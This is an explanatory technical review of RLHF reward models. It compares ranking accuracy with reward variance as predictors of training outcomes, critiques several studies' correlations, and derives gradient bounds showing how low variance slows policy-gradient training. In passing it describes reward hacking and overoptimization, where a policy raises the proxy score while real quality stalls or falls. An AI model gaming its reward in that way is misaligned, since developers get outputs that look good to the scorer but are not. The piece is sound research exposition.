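# Reward variance and ranking accuracy as predictors of how much RLHF improves a language model

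## Reward models, ranking accuracy and reward variance

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or safety, which people can recognise in a text but cannot easily express as a formula. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of outputs to score each output numerically, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that score highly.

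The outcome of RLHF depends heavily on the reward model. Researchers mostly judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that accuracy alone is not enough. They drew attention to reward variance, the spread of the reward model's scores over the outputs that the language model produces, which affects how fast training progresses. Determining whether variance helps predict the result of training requires exact definitions of both quantities, which follow from how the training works.

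### From preference pairs to a score

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used RLHF on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the steps that later work typically follows. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations of good answers, then collect comparisons between outputs to train a reward model. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives the language model's outputs.

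The labels are comparisons because people are poor at giving absolute scores. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to make fine numerical distinctions consistently. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example of a preference pair. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date. The person who had asked preferred the second answer. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs.

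To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred output, $y_l$ for the other one and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The model gives the probability of the observed preference as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

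Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The reward model itself is normally a language model with its output layer removed and, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, a small linear layer in its place that produces one number. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

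over the preference pairs. This loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred output leads by two points and 0.02 when it leads by four. It goes on falling after the order is already right, so training shapes the size of the gaps as well as their direction.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose the constant so that the human demonstrations had an average score of zero.

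### Training the policy

Reinforcement learning has its own name for the language model in training: it is the *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over outputs $y$ for each prompt $x$, with parameters $\theta$. In the notation of Razin and colleagues, the last step of RLHF maximises

$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{S}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

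Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of training prompts, $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the initial policy, meaning the model after training on demonstrations. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over outputs of the current policy $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more, and the coefficient $\lambda \geq 0$ controls how strongly it is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for such a penalty, including that it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid.

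Three policy-gradient algorithms do the maximising: PPO (proximal policy optimization), RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). They sample outputs from the policy, score them, and change $\theta$ to make outputs with above-average scores more probable and outputs with below-average scores less probable. An output's *advantage* is its score minus the average score of the policy's outputs for the same prompt. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate that average and how they limit the size of each change to $\theta$.

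The algorithm raises the *proxy reward*, which is the reward model's score, but developers want to raise the *ground-truth reward*, the real quality of the output, which nobody can observe directly. In *reward hacking*, the proxy reward keeps rising while the ground-truth reward stalls or falls. Human labels are too expensive for tracking the ground-truth reward throughout many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. Most experiments since then, including those of Razin and colleagues, have used a strong reward model in the same role. This makes the ground truth measurable, but it replaces human judgement with another model's.

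### Ranking accuracy

Let $r_{\mathrm{G}}$ be the ground-truth reward and $\mathcal{D}$ a distribution over pairs of outputs for the prompt $x$. Razin and colleagues define the accuracy of a reward model as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r_{\mathrm{RM}}) = P_{\{y,y'\} \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big(\mathrm{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

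and average it over prompts. On a data set of human preferences the calculation is simpler. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, counts the pairs in which the preferred output has the strictly higher score and divides by the number of pairs. A tie counts as an error there. Under the definition above, a tie is right if the ground truth is tied too.

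Disagreement between people puts a practical ceiling on how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. In a test for the InstructGPT paper, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so an accuracy of 72% can be about as good as the labels allow. If a model supplies the ground truth instead, the labels are consistent and 100% accuracy is possible.

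Accuracy depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which is the most easily overlooked part of the definition. Accuracy is *on-policy* if the pairs are sampled from the policy being trained, and *off-policy* if they come from another source, such as other language models. Reward model benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (2025), which covers many domains, report accuracy on a collection that does not depend on the policy a developer means to train. During RLHF, however, the reward model scores only the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues point out that benchmark accuracy can mislead if these outputs look very different from those in the benchmark.

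### Reward variance

For a policy $\pi_\theta$, a prompt $x$ and a reward model $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$, the reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's outputs for that prompt. It is on-policy by definition, and it is also the average squared advantage, computed with the reward model's scores. Researchers usually report its mean over many prompts.

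An equivalent form makes the comparison with accuracy direct. Draw two outputs $y$ and $y'$ independently from the policy and write $r$ and $r'$ for their scores. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-r')^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] + \mathbb{E}[r'^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[r'] = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[r]^2\big) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}[r],$$

because the two draws have the same distribution. The variance is half the expected squared difference between the scores of two sampled outputs. If the possible outputs are $y_1, y_2, \dots$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and scores $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the same fact reads

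$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j\, (r_i - r_j)^2.$$

Each pair of outputs contributes its squared reward gap to the reward variance, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce both. Accuracy depends on the sign of each gap, which squaring removes. Dividing every gap by a thousand would leave accuracy unchanged but reduce the variance by a factor of a million. A large gap in the wrong direction adds as much to the variance as an equally large gap in the right direction. A gap between two outputs that the policy rarely produces adds almost nothing, even if the gap is large.

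### Putting scores on a common scale

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a positive constant $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$ but leaves the ranking and the relative gaps between scores unchanged. If one reward model has a raw variance of 4 and another has a raw variance of 1, the difference may therefore reflect only the scale of their scores. Such differences in scale are common. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of methods for learning from preferences, notes that reward models trained under different settings can have very different output ranges.

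Researchers deal with this by normalising rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over the initial policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the initial policy's average score was zero, scaled the gold scores to unit variance, and rescaled the proxies to fit the gold model's preferences. Razin and colleagues sampled 10 outputs from the initial policy for each of 500 training prompts. For each reward model, they computed the mean and standard deviation of all 5,000 scores, then subtracted that mean from every score and divided the result by that standard deviation.

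Reward models can still differ in reward variance after this last procedure, because it pools the scores from all prompts. The total variance of the 5,000 scores is the sum of the average variance within a prompt, which is the reward variance, and the variance of the prompts' average scores. Normalisation sets the total to 1, so the average reward variance afterwards is roughly the share of the total variance that lies within prompts. Suppose a reward model gives every answer to a cookery question a score near 2 and every answer to a legal question a score near −2. Its scores vary widely overall but hardly differ for any one prompt, so its normalised reward variance is close to zero. Dividing the scores for each prompt by that prompt's standard deviation, as some training algorithms do, would make all the variances equal.

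### Variances of other kinds

The word variance has an older and more common use in reinforcement learning. No developer can average over all possible outputs, so the algorithm estimates the gradient, the direction in which to change $\theta$, from a group of $G$ sampled outputs:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(r(x,y_i) - b_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The gradient estimate varies from one group of samples to another, and its variance measures how much. The term $b_i$ is a baseline, which in RLOO is the mean score of the other outputs in the group. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the standard result that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the output it is paired with. Developers subtract it to reduce noise in the gradient estimate, and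 a larger group also reduces that noise. Neither changes the reward variance, which is the spread of scores that the algorithm learns from and depends on the reward model and the policy, not on the number of samples.

Reward variance also differs from disagreement among several reward models. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models that were trained under identical conditions but scored the same outputs differently. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance across the ten models for an accepted answer ran from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about two points. Part of this may come from constant offsets between the models, which do not affect any preference. *RewardUQ* likewise measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores for one output. These calculations compare different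 models' scores for the same output, whereas reward variance measures how much one model's scores vary across outputs. Ten identical copies of one reward model would show no disagreement but could still have a large reward variance. The distinction matters in practice because one of the methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) lowers the reward of outputs on which the models disagree, and someone who confused the two quantities might penalise the reward variance that training needs.

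### A four-output example

Suppose a policy can give only four outputs to a prompt. Two reward models, A and B, score them on a common scale.

| Output | Policy probability | Ground-truth reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.199 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four outputs make six pairs. Reward model A orders all six correctly. Reward model B wrongly scores output 1 above output 2 but orders the other five pairs correctly. With equal weight on every pair, A's ranking accuracy is 100% and B's is 83%.

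The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score. Under the policy, model A has an average score of 0.00798 and an average squared score of 0.00111, so its variance is about 0.001. Model B has an average score of −0.0495 and an average squared score of 0.12575, so its variance is about 0.123, about 118 times model A's.

In the sum over pairs, about 94% of A's small variance comes from the pairs that include output 4, which the policy produces once in a thousand samples. A's scores for the other three outputs, which make up 99.9% of samples, differ by at most 0.02. B's scores for those three differ from one another by half a point or more, and the pair B ranks incorrectly accounts for 30% of its variance. The comparison depends on the two models sharing a common scale, because multiplying all of A's scores by 11 would raise its variance to 0.127, above B's, without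 changing any ranking.

Model B's accuracy also depends on which pairs one counts. B misranks only outputs 1 and 2, which are the policy's two most frequent outputs and so the pair that on-policy sampling produces most often. Two independent samples from the policy differ 62% of the time, and in 30% of all draws they are outputs 1 and 2. Among on-policy draws in which the two outputs differ, B's accuracy drops from 83% to 52%, while A's remains at 100%.

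## How well ranking accuracy predicts the result of RLHF

The direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy on it and evaluate the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as expensive and noisy, and says the result also depends on the algorithm, the amount of computation and other training settings. Measuring ranking accuracy is far less expensive. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a main reason for its popularity is that it requires only people's preference labels, not direct access to the ground-truth reward. Ranking accuracy is a useful substitute only if more accurate reward models tend to produce better policies.

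Researchers test whether ranking accuracy predicts the result of RLHF by training the same initial policy separately with each of several reward models, then comparing the models' accuracy with the quality of the resulting policies. They usually report a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, or a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Both range from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means little or no relation. Each data point requires a full training run, so the number of points is small.

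### The studies of 2024

Razin and colleagues argued in 2025 that accuracy alone is not enough, citing three studies in which more accurate reward models had not necessarily produced stronger language models. The evidence from 2024 was more limited and more mixed than these citations suggest.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington compared four reward models with 13 or 70 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback, a set of synthetic preferences, or a mixture of six data sets. They scored each one on *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of comparisons in which one answer is better for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false fact in the other. They also tested the reward models with best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training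 the policy. They then used PPO with each reward model to train Tülu 2 13B, an openly released language model, and averaged its results over 11 benchmarks. The average before PPO was 56.8.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-16 average | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
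| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The best-of-16 column covers only benchmarks that call for long answers, so its values are not comparable with those in the last column. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy, and the one with the lowest score produced the second best. The researchers give no correlation coefficient, but the Spearman correlation between RewardBench score and policy average, calculated from the table, is −0.8. Four models are too few to establish a relation, because chance alone would produce a coefficient at least that far from zero a third of the time.

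The last column also varies little. PPO raised the average by at least 4.8 points with every reward model, and the four policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points. Most of the best policy's advantage came from GSM, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 58.0% and the others between 51.0% and 53.0%. Which reward model looked best depended on the outcome measure, since the policy trained with the 70B mixture model came third on the overall average but was clearly ahead on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

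Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Their reward models were checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of classifiers for relevance, factuality and completeness. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. They present the results as three-dimensional surfaces, which peak at moderate accuracy in all three tasks, but they don't report a correlation coefficient or the number of checkpoints.

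The way Chen and colleagues measured the outcome weakens this result. They scored the policies with three separate reward models whose accuracy was 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than the best checkpoints under test. Reward models that are wrong in 22% to 30% of cases may well show a peak in the wrong place. Each configuration also appears to have been run with only one random seed. Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains the result, but they leave testing this to future work.

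For the smallest policy, Chen and colleagues also compared the rewards from the most accurate reward model checkpoint with those from the checkpoint that produced the best policy. The second checkpoint's rewards were higher and more variable in the relevance task, higher but less variable in the factuality task, and lower but more variable in the completeness task. The paper's discussion contradicts these results by describing the factuality rewards as more varied. These figures describe rewards over the course of training, when the policies had already diverged, rather than the spread for a single prompt, so they offer little evidence for or against reward variance as a predictor.

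Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used the most realistic outcome measure of that year, human judgement. They trained one base model with several reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policies. They also used the votes to choose among 12 metrics for a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains 16,038 human preferences between the answers of 20 language models, and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can check for correctness.

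This result may not carry over to policy-gradient training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Frick and colleagues trained their policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed set of preference pairs. In DPO, the reward model typically determines only which output in each pair counts as preferred. The size of the gap between the two scores then has no effect, so the experiment cannot show whether reward variance matters.

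### Where accuracy predicted well

The best result for accuracy comes from a controlled experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the ground truth while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Wen and colleagues optimised it both by best-of-N sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the outcome by

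$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average ground-truth reward, $\pi_0$ the initial policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised for the proxy and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised for the ground truth with the same settings. A value of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the ground truth itself, and 0 means that it brought no improvement.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Picking the most accurate proxy was also sensible, since with PPO the resulting policy's rank had a harmonic mean of about 1.9 out of nine. Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak, which is harsh for coefficients of this size, but they point out that proxies of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

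They also worked out what accuracy should predict in a simple case. Suppose the proxy reward is the ground-truth reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. For each additional point of proxy reward, the expected ground-truth reward then rises by

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Wen and colleagues calculated the link between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a closed form. With the arcsine in degrees,

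$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{180^\circ}.$$

An accuracy of 60% implies that about 10% of a gain in proxy reward is real, 75% implies half, and 90% implies about 90%. In this case accuracy is all a developer needs to know about $d$. The experiment's results did not fit the formula. Stronger best-of-N selection hardly ever lowered the ground-truth reward when one reward model served as the ground truth, but with another it did so for nearly all proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first setting. At least some of the errors were therefore not independent noise.

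The design favoured accuracy because the ten reward models shared an architecture and differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong, and because the ground truth was the same kind of model as the proxies. The 90 combinations are also not independent observations, since they all came from those ten models. The result still shows that accuracy can be informative when reward models differ widely in quality for a single reason. *RewardBench 2* also reports a high correlation between its scores and downstream performance, although Lai and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N sampling and describe a discrepancy for RLHF.

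### Newer results

Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which are language models that write a rationale before choosing the better of two outputs. They first compared two with almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, where RRM-32B scored 74.7% and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%. They then used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B deteriorated sharply.

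Judging by the rationales, a possible reason is that RRM-32B often chose the right output on irrelevant grounds, for instance because it contained a bulleted list, when the real difference was that the other output was insensitive. On HelpSteer3, 59% of its correct verdicts had a rationale that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues therefore proposed a fidelity score, the share of comparisons in which both the verdict and the rationale are right. For seven reward models, all used to train Qwen3-8B, they correlated this score with the trained policies' average on eight benchmarks. The table gives the published Pearson correlations and those recalculated from the paper's figures without RRM-32B.

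| Test set | Accuracy, 7 models | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, 7 models | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.81 | 0.947 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.66 | 0.924 | 0.81 |
| PPE preferences | 0.220 | 0.65 | 0.963 | 0.92 |

One reward model accounts for most of the difference between the two metrics. The difference still matters, because this is the kind of reward model a developer would most want a metric to identify, and accuracy did not. But the low coefficients are not evidence that the relation is generally weak. With seven models, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.366 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9.

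Lai and colleagues were also testing their own metric. Two of the seven reward models came from a training method that rewards matching rationales, so they were likely to do well on fidelity. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and judged whether other rationales agreed with them. As might be expected given that role, it also had the highest fidelity of the models compared on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2. In a check on 53 examples, its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.90 out of 1.

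Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can recognise what suits a particular user. Both answers in each of their 2,830 pairs are of good general quality, but only one meets the user's personal criteria. They used six reward models to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, with PPO and no KL penalty. A larger language model then judged the policies' answers against the users' criteria. The reward models' accuracy on the new benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with the PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-16 results. For two older sets of personalised preferences, the correlation with the PPO results was 0.03 for the set drawn from Chatbot Arena and 0.14 for the one drawn from PRISM.

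Again, the correlation depends heavily on a single reward model. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and PPO results rises from 0.37 to 0.90. That model was the least accurate of the six, at 54% on average, yet it produced the second-best policy. The most accurate reward model, InternLM2-7B, produced the best policy, which supports accuracy as a predictor. Some training runs also seem to have failed, since two of the six trained policies ended below the initial policy's average score of 0.136. The policy trained with InternLM2-20B fell to 0.007 on questions about art and entertainment.

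Ma and colleagues defend their rankings with confidence intervals of about ±3 percentage points for each reward model's accuracy in each subject area. These intervals reflect the number of test pairs, but the correlation is uncertain mainly because it is based on only six reward models. The comparison with the older sets is also uneven, because the judge used the same personal criteria that Ma and colleagues used to build their own pairs.

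### Possible causes of a weak correlation

The test set may not resemble what the reward model scores during training. Wen and colleagues found clear evidence that a mismatch in prompts matters in best-of-N sampling. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, while accuracy in other categories had a correlation of at most 0.34. This pattern disappeared with PPO, where the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15. They suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another when all of them train the same policy. The Spearman correlation for PPO also weakened steadily as they rewrote a larger share of the test prompts.

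It is less clear whether unfamiliar outputs are the main problem. If they were, accuracy on the policy's own outputs should predict the result of RLHF much better. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, on-policy accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 with PPO results, compared with 0.61 for accuracy on the original RewardBench answers. For best-of-N sampling, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.75. The quality of the outputs mattered more than their origin. The most informative pairs for PPO contained a very good output and a middling one, while those for best-of-N sampling contained a middling output and a poor one. This is likely because PPO moves the policy further from its starting point than best-of-N sampling does, so the reward model has to distinguish between better outputs than the initial policy usually produces.

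When reward models have similar accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and outcome is lower, even if the underlying relation stays the same. The seven models in *R-Align* differed by only 3.4 percentage points on HelpSteer3. If the correlation is 0.75 in a varied group of reward models, it would be about 0.49 in a group with half the spread in accuracy and the same scatter around the line. Random differences between training runs add to the scatter and lower the correlation further. These two effects could explain weak correlations among leading reward models, but not a reliably negative one like the one Frick and colleagues report.

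Errors in the test labels have a similar effect. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, a reward model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a true accuracy difference of five points shrinks to three, which may be too small to detect with a small test set. Random errors do not change the expected order of the reward models, but systematic errors can. For example, if labellers favour long answers, a reward model with the same bias gets a higher measured accuracy. The human votes in PPE may contain both kinds of error. In tests by Lai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with these votes only 62.7% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B agreed 65.2% of the time.

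Even with perfect labels and representative pairs, accuracy does not measure every property of a reward model that could affect training. A reward model can rank pairs correctly for reasons that stop holding once the policy starts to exploit them, which is the failure that Lai and colleagues describe. Because accuracy is an average, it can also hide a serious weakness in one area. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a comparison of reward models with the metrics used to evaluate generated text, cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations predict policy performance better than averages do. The paper also suggests that benchmarks overlook poor calibration, but Wen and colleagues found almost no link between expected calibration error and PPO results (a correlation of 0.06).

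The size of the gaps between scores, which affects PPO through the advantage, is another such property. Wen and colleagues tried a metric that accounts for these gaps, the Pearson correlation between the proxy's scores and the ground truth's over five outputs per prompt. It predicted PPO results only slightly better than accuracy on the same outputs (0.69 compared with 0.67). But their design may have hidden the effect of the gaps. If a share $\alpha$ of perfectly consistent labels is flipped, a reward model trained on them with the Bradley-Terry loss fits best when the scores of the two outputs in a pair differ by $\log((1-\alpha)/\alpha)$. That is 2.9 points for 5% flipped labels and 1.7 points for 15%. More label noise would have reduced both the accuracy of the reward models and the spread of their scores, so both may contribute to the correlation of 0.61.

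## How low reward variance slows policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient updates depend on the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores as well as on their order. If all of a policy's likely outputs score nearly the same, their advantages are close to zero and training hardly changes the policy, even if the reward model ranks every output correctly. The calculation is easiest to follow for an artificial policy with one adjustable parameter for each possible output.

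### A policy with one logit per output

In a *tabular policy*, each output $y$ has its own parameter $\theta_y$, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta_{y'}}}.$$

Take a single prompt and leave out the KL penalty. Write $V_{\mathrm{RM}}$ for the policy's average score and $A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(y) - V_{\mathrm{RM}}$ for an output's advantage. Differentiating the average score gives

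$$\frac{\partial V_{\mathrm{RM}}}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi_\theta(y)\, A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y).$$

Each logit therefore moves at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage, so the logit of a rare output moves very slowly, however high its score. The squared length of the whole gradient is the sum of the squares of these rates:

$$\|\nabla V_{\mathrm{RM}}\|^2 = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)^2 A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}].$$

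The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. The length (norm) of the gradient therefore cannot exceed the standard deviation of the scores. The average score does not appear in this limit, so a policy whose outputs are all equally good has almost no gradient, and the same is true if they are all equally bad.

The reward variance is an upper bound on the squared gradient norm, which can be much smaller because it weights each squared advantage by the square of the output's probability, while the variance weights it by the probability itself. In the four-output example, model A has a variance of 0.00105 but a squared gradient norm of 0.000023, about 45 times smaller, because most of its variance comes from the rare output 4. Model B has a variance of 0.123 and a squared gradient norm of 0.031, about four times smaller.

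### From single logits to language models

A language model has no separate logit for each complete output. It writes an output one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and the same parameters produce the logits for every next token. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that low variance still implies a small gradient. For rewards between −1 and 1, their bound is

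$$\|\nabla_\theta V_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)\| \le 6\, L\, J_x\, \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big]^{1/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the output in tokens. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the next-token logits with respect to the model's parameters. Its largest norm for the prompt, $J_x$, measures how strongly the logits can respond to a change in the parameters.

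The proof splits the outputs into those whose scores lie within $c$ of the average and those further away. Outputs near the average have small advantages and contribute at most $2LJ_x c$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the policy produces one of the other outputs with probability at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$, so these contribute at most $4LJ_x \mathrm{Var}/c^2$. Choosing $c = \mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ and adding the two terms gives the bound.

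A shorter argument gives a tighter bound than the published one. The gradient is the average of $A_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's outputs, and the norm of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is at most $2LJ_x$. The average absolute advantage is at most the standard deviation of the reward, so the norm of the gradient is at most $2LJ_x\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}}$. If every gap between rewards shrinks by a factor of 1,000, this bound shrinks by the same factor, while the published bound shrinks by a factor of 100.

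Neither the KL penalty nor PPO removes the problem. With the penalty, the relevant variance is that of the reward minus $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so this equals the ordinary reward variance. PPO maximises a modified objective that discourages large changes to the policy. The gradient of this objective equals that of the average reward at the start of each iteration, and the two differ later only in proportion to how far the policy has moved.

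Adam, the optimiser that developers normally use for this training, does not solve the problem when only some prompts have low reward variance. It rescales the combined gradient of a batch, so those prompts still contribute almost nothing compared with the others in their batch. This reasoning does not cover a reward model with low variance on every prompt, because Adam would then enlarge the whole gradient, including the noise from sampling.

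### Early evidence from small models

Razin and colleagues tested the 2023 result on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation data sets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. They trained each model either with PPO or by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates reference answers. Three of the data sets contained many prompts with almost no reward variance and a low average reward. In one of them, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer a question about a passage, but the pretrained model often just continued the passage, so all its outputs received about the same low reward.

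PPO improved the reward on these low-variance prompts much less than on others. Across prompts, the correlation between the reward's initial standard deviation and the size of the change in average reward was 0.48 for NarrativeQA and 0.46 for ToTTo, where the task is to describe a table in one sentence. With supervised fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16. On IMDB, a data set of film reviews, the correlation was 0.72 with both methods, because most prompts with low variance already had a high reward. PPO also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on data sets where more prompts had low variance.

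These correlations may instead arise because good outputs are rare and an algorithm that relies on samples never finds them. To test this, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could calculate the gradient exactly. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a single label with 1 and all others with −1. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among those the model had learned to give, so nearly all of its probable answers earned −1. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time. It succeeded on the other examples, and supervised fine-tuning quickly learned both kinds of example.

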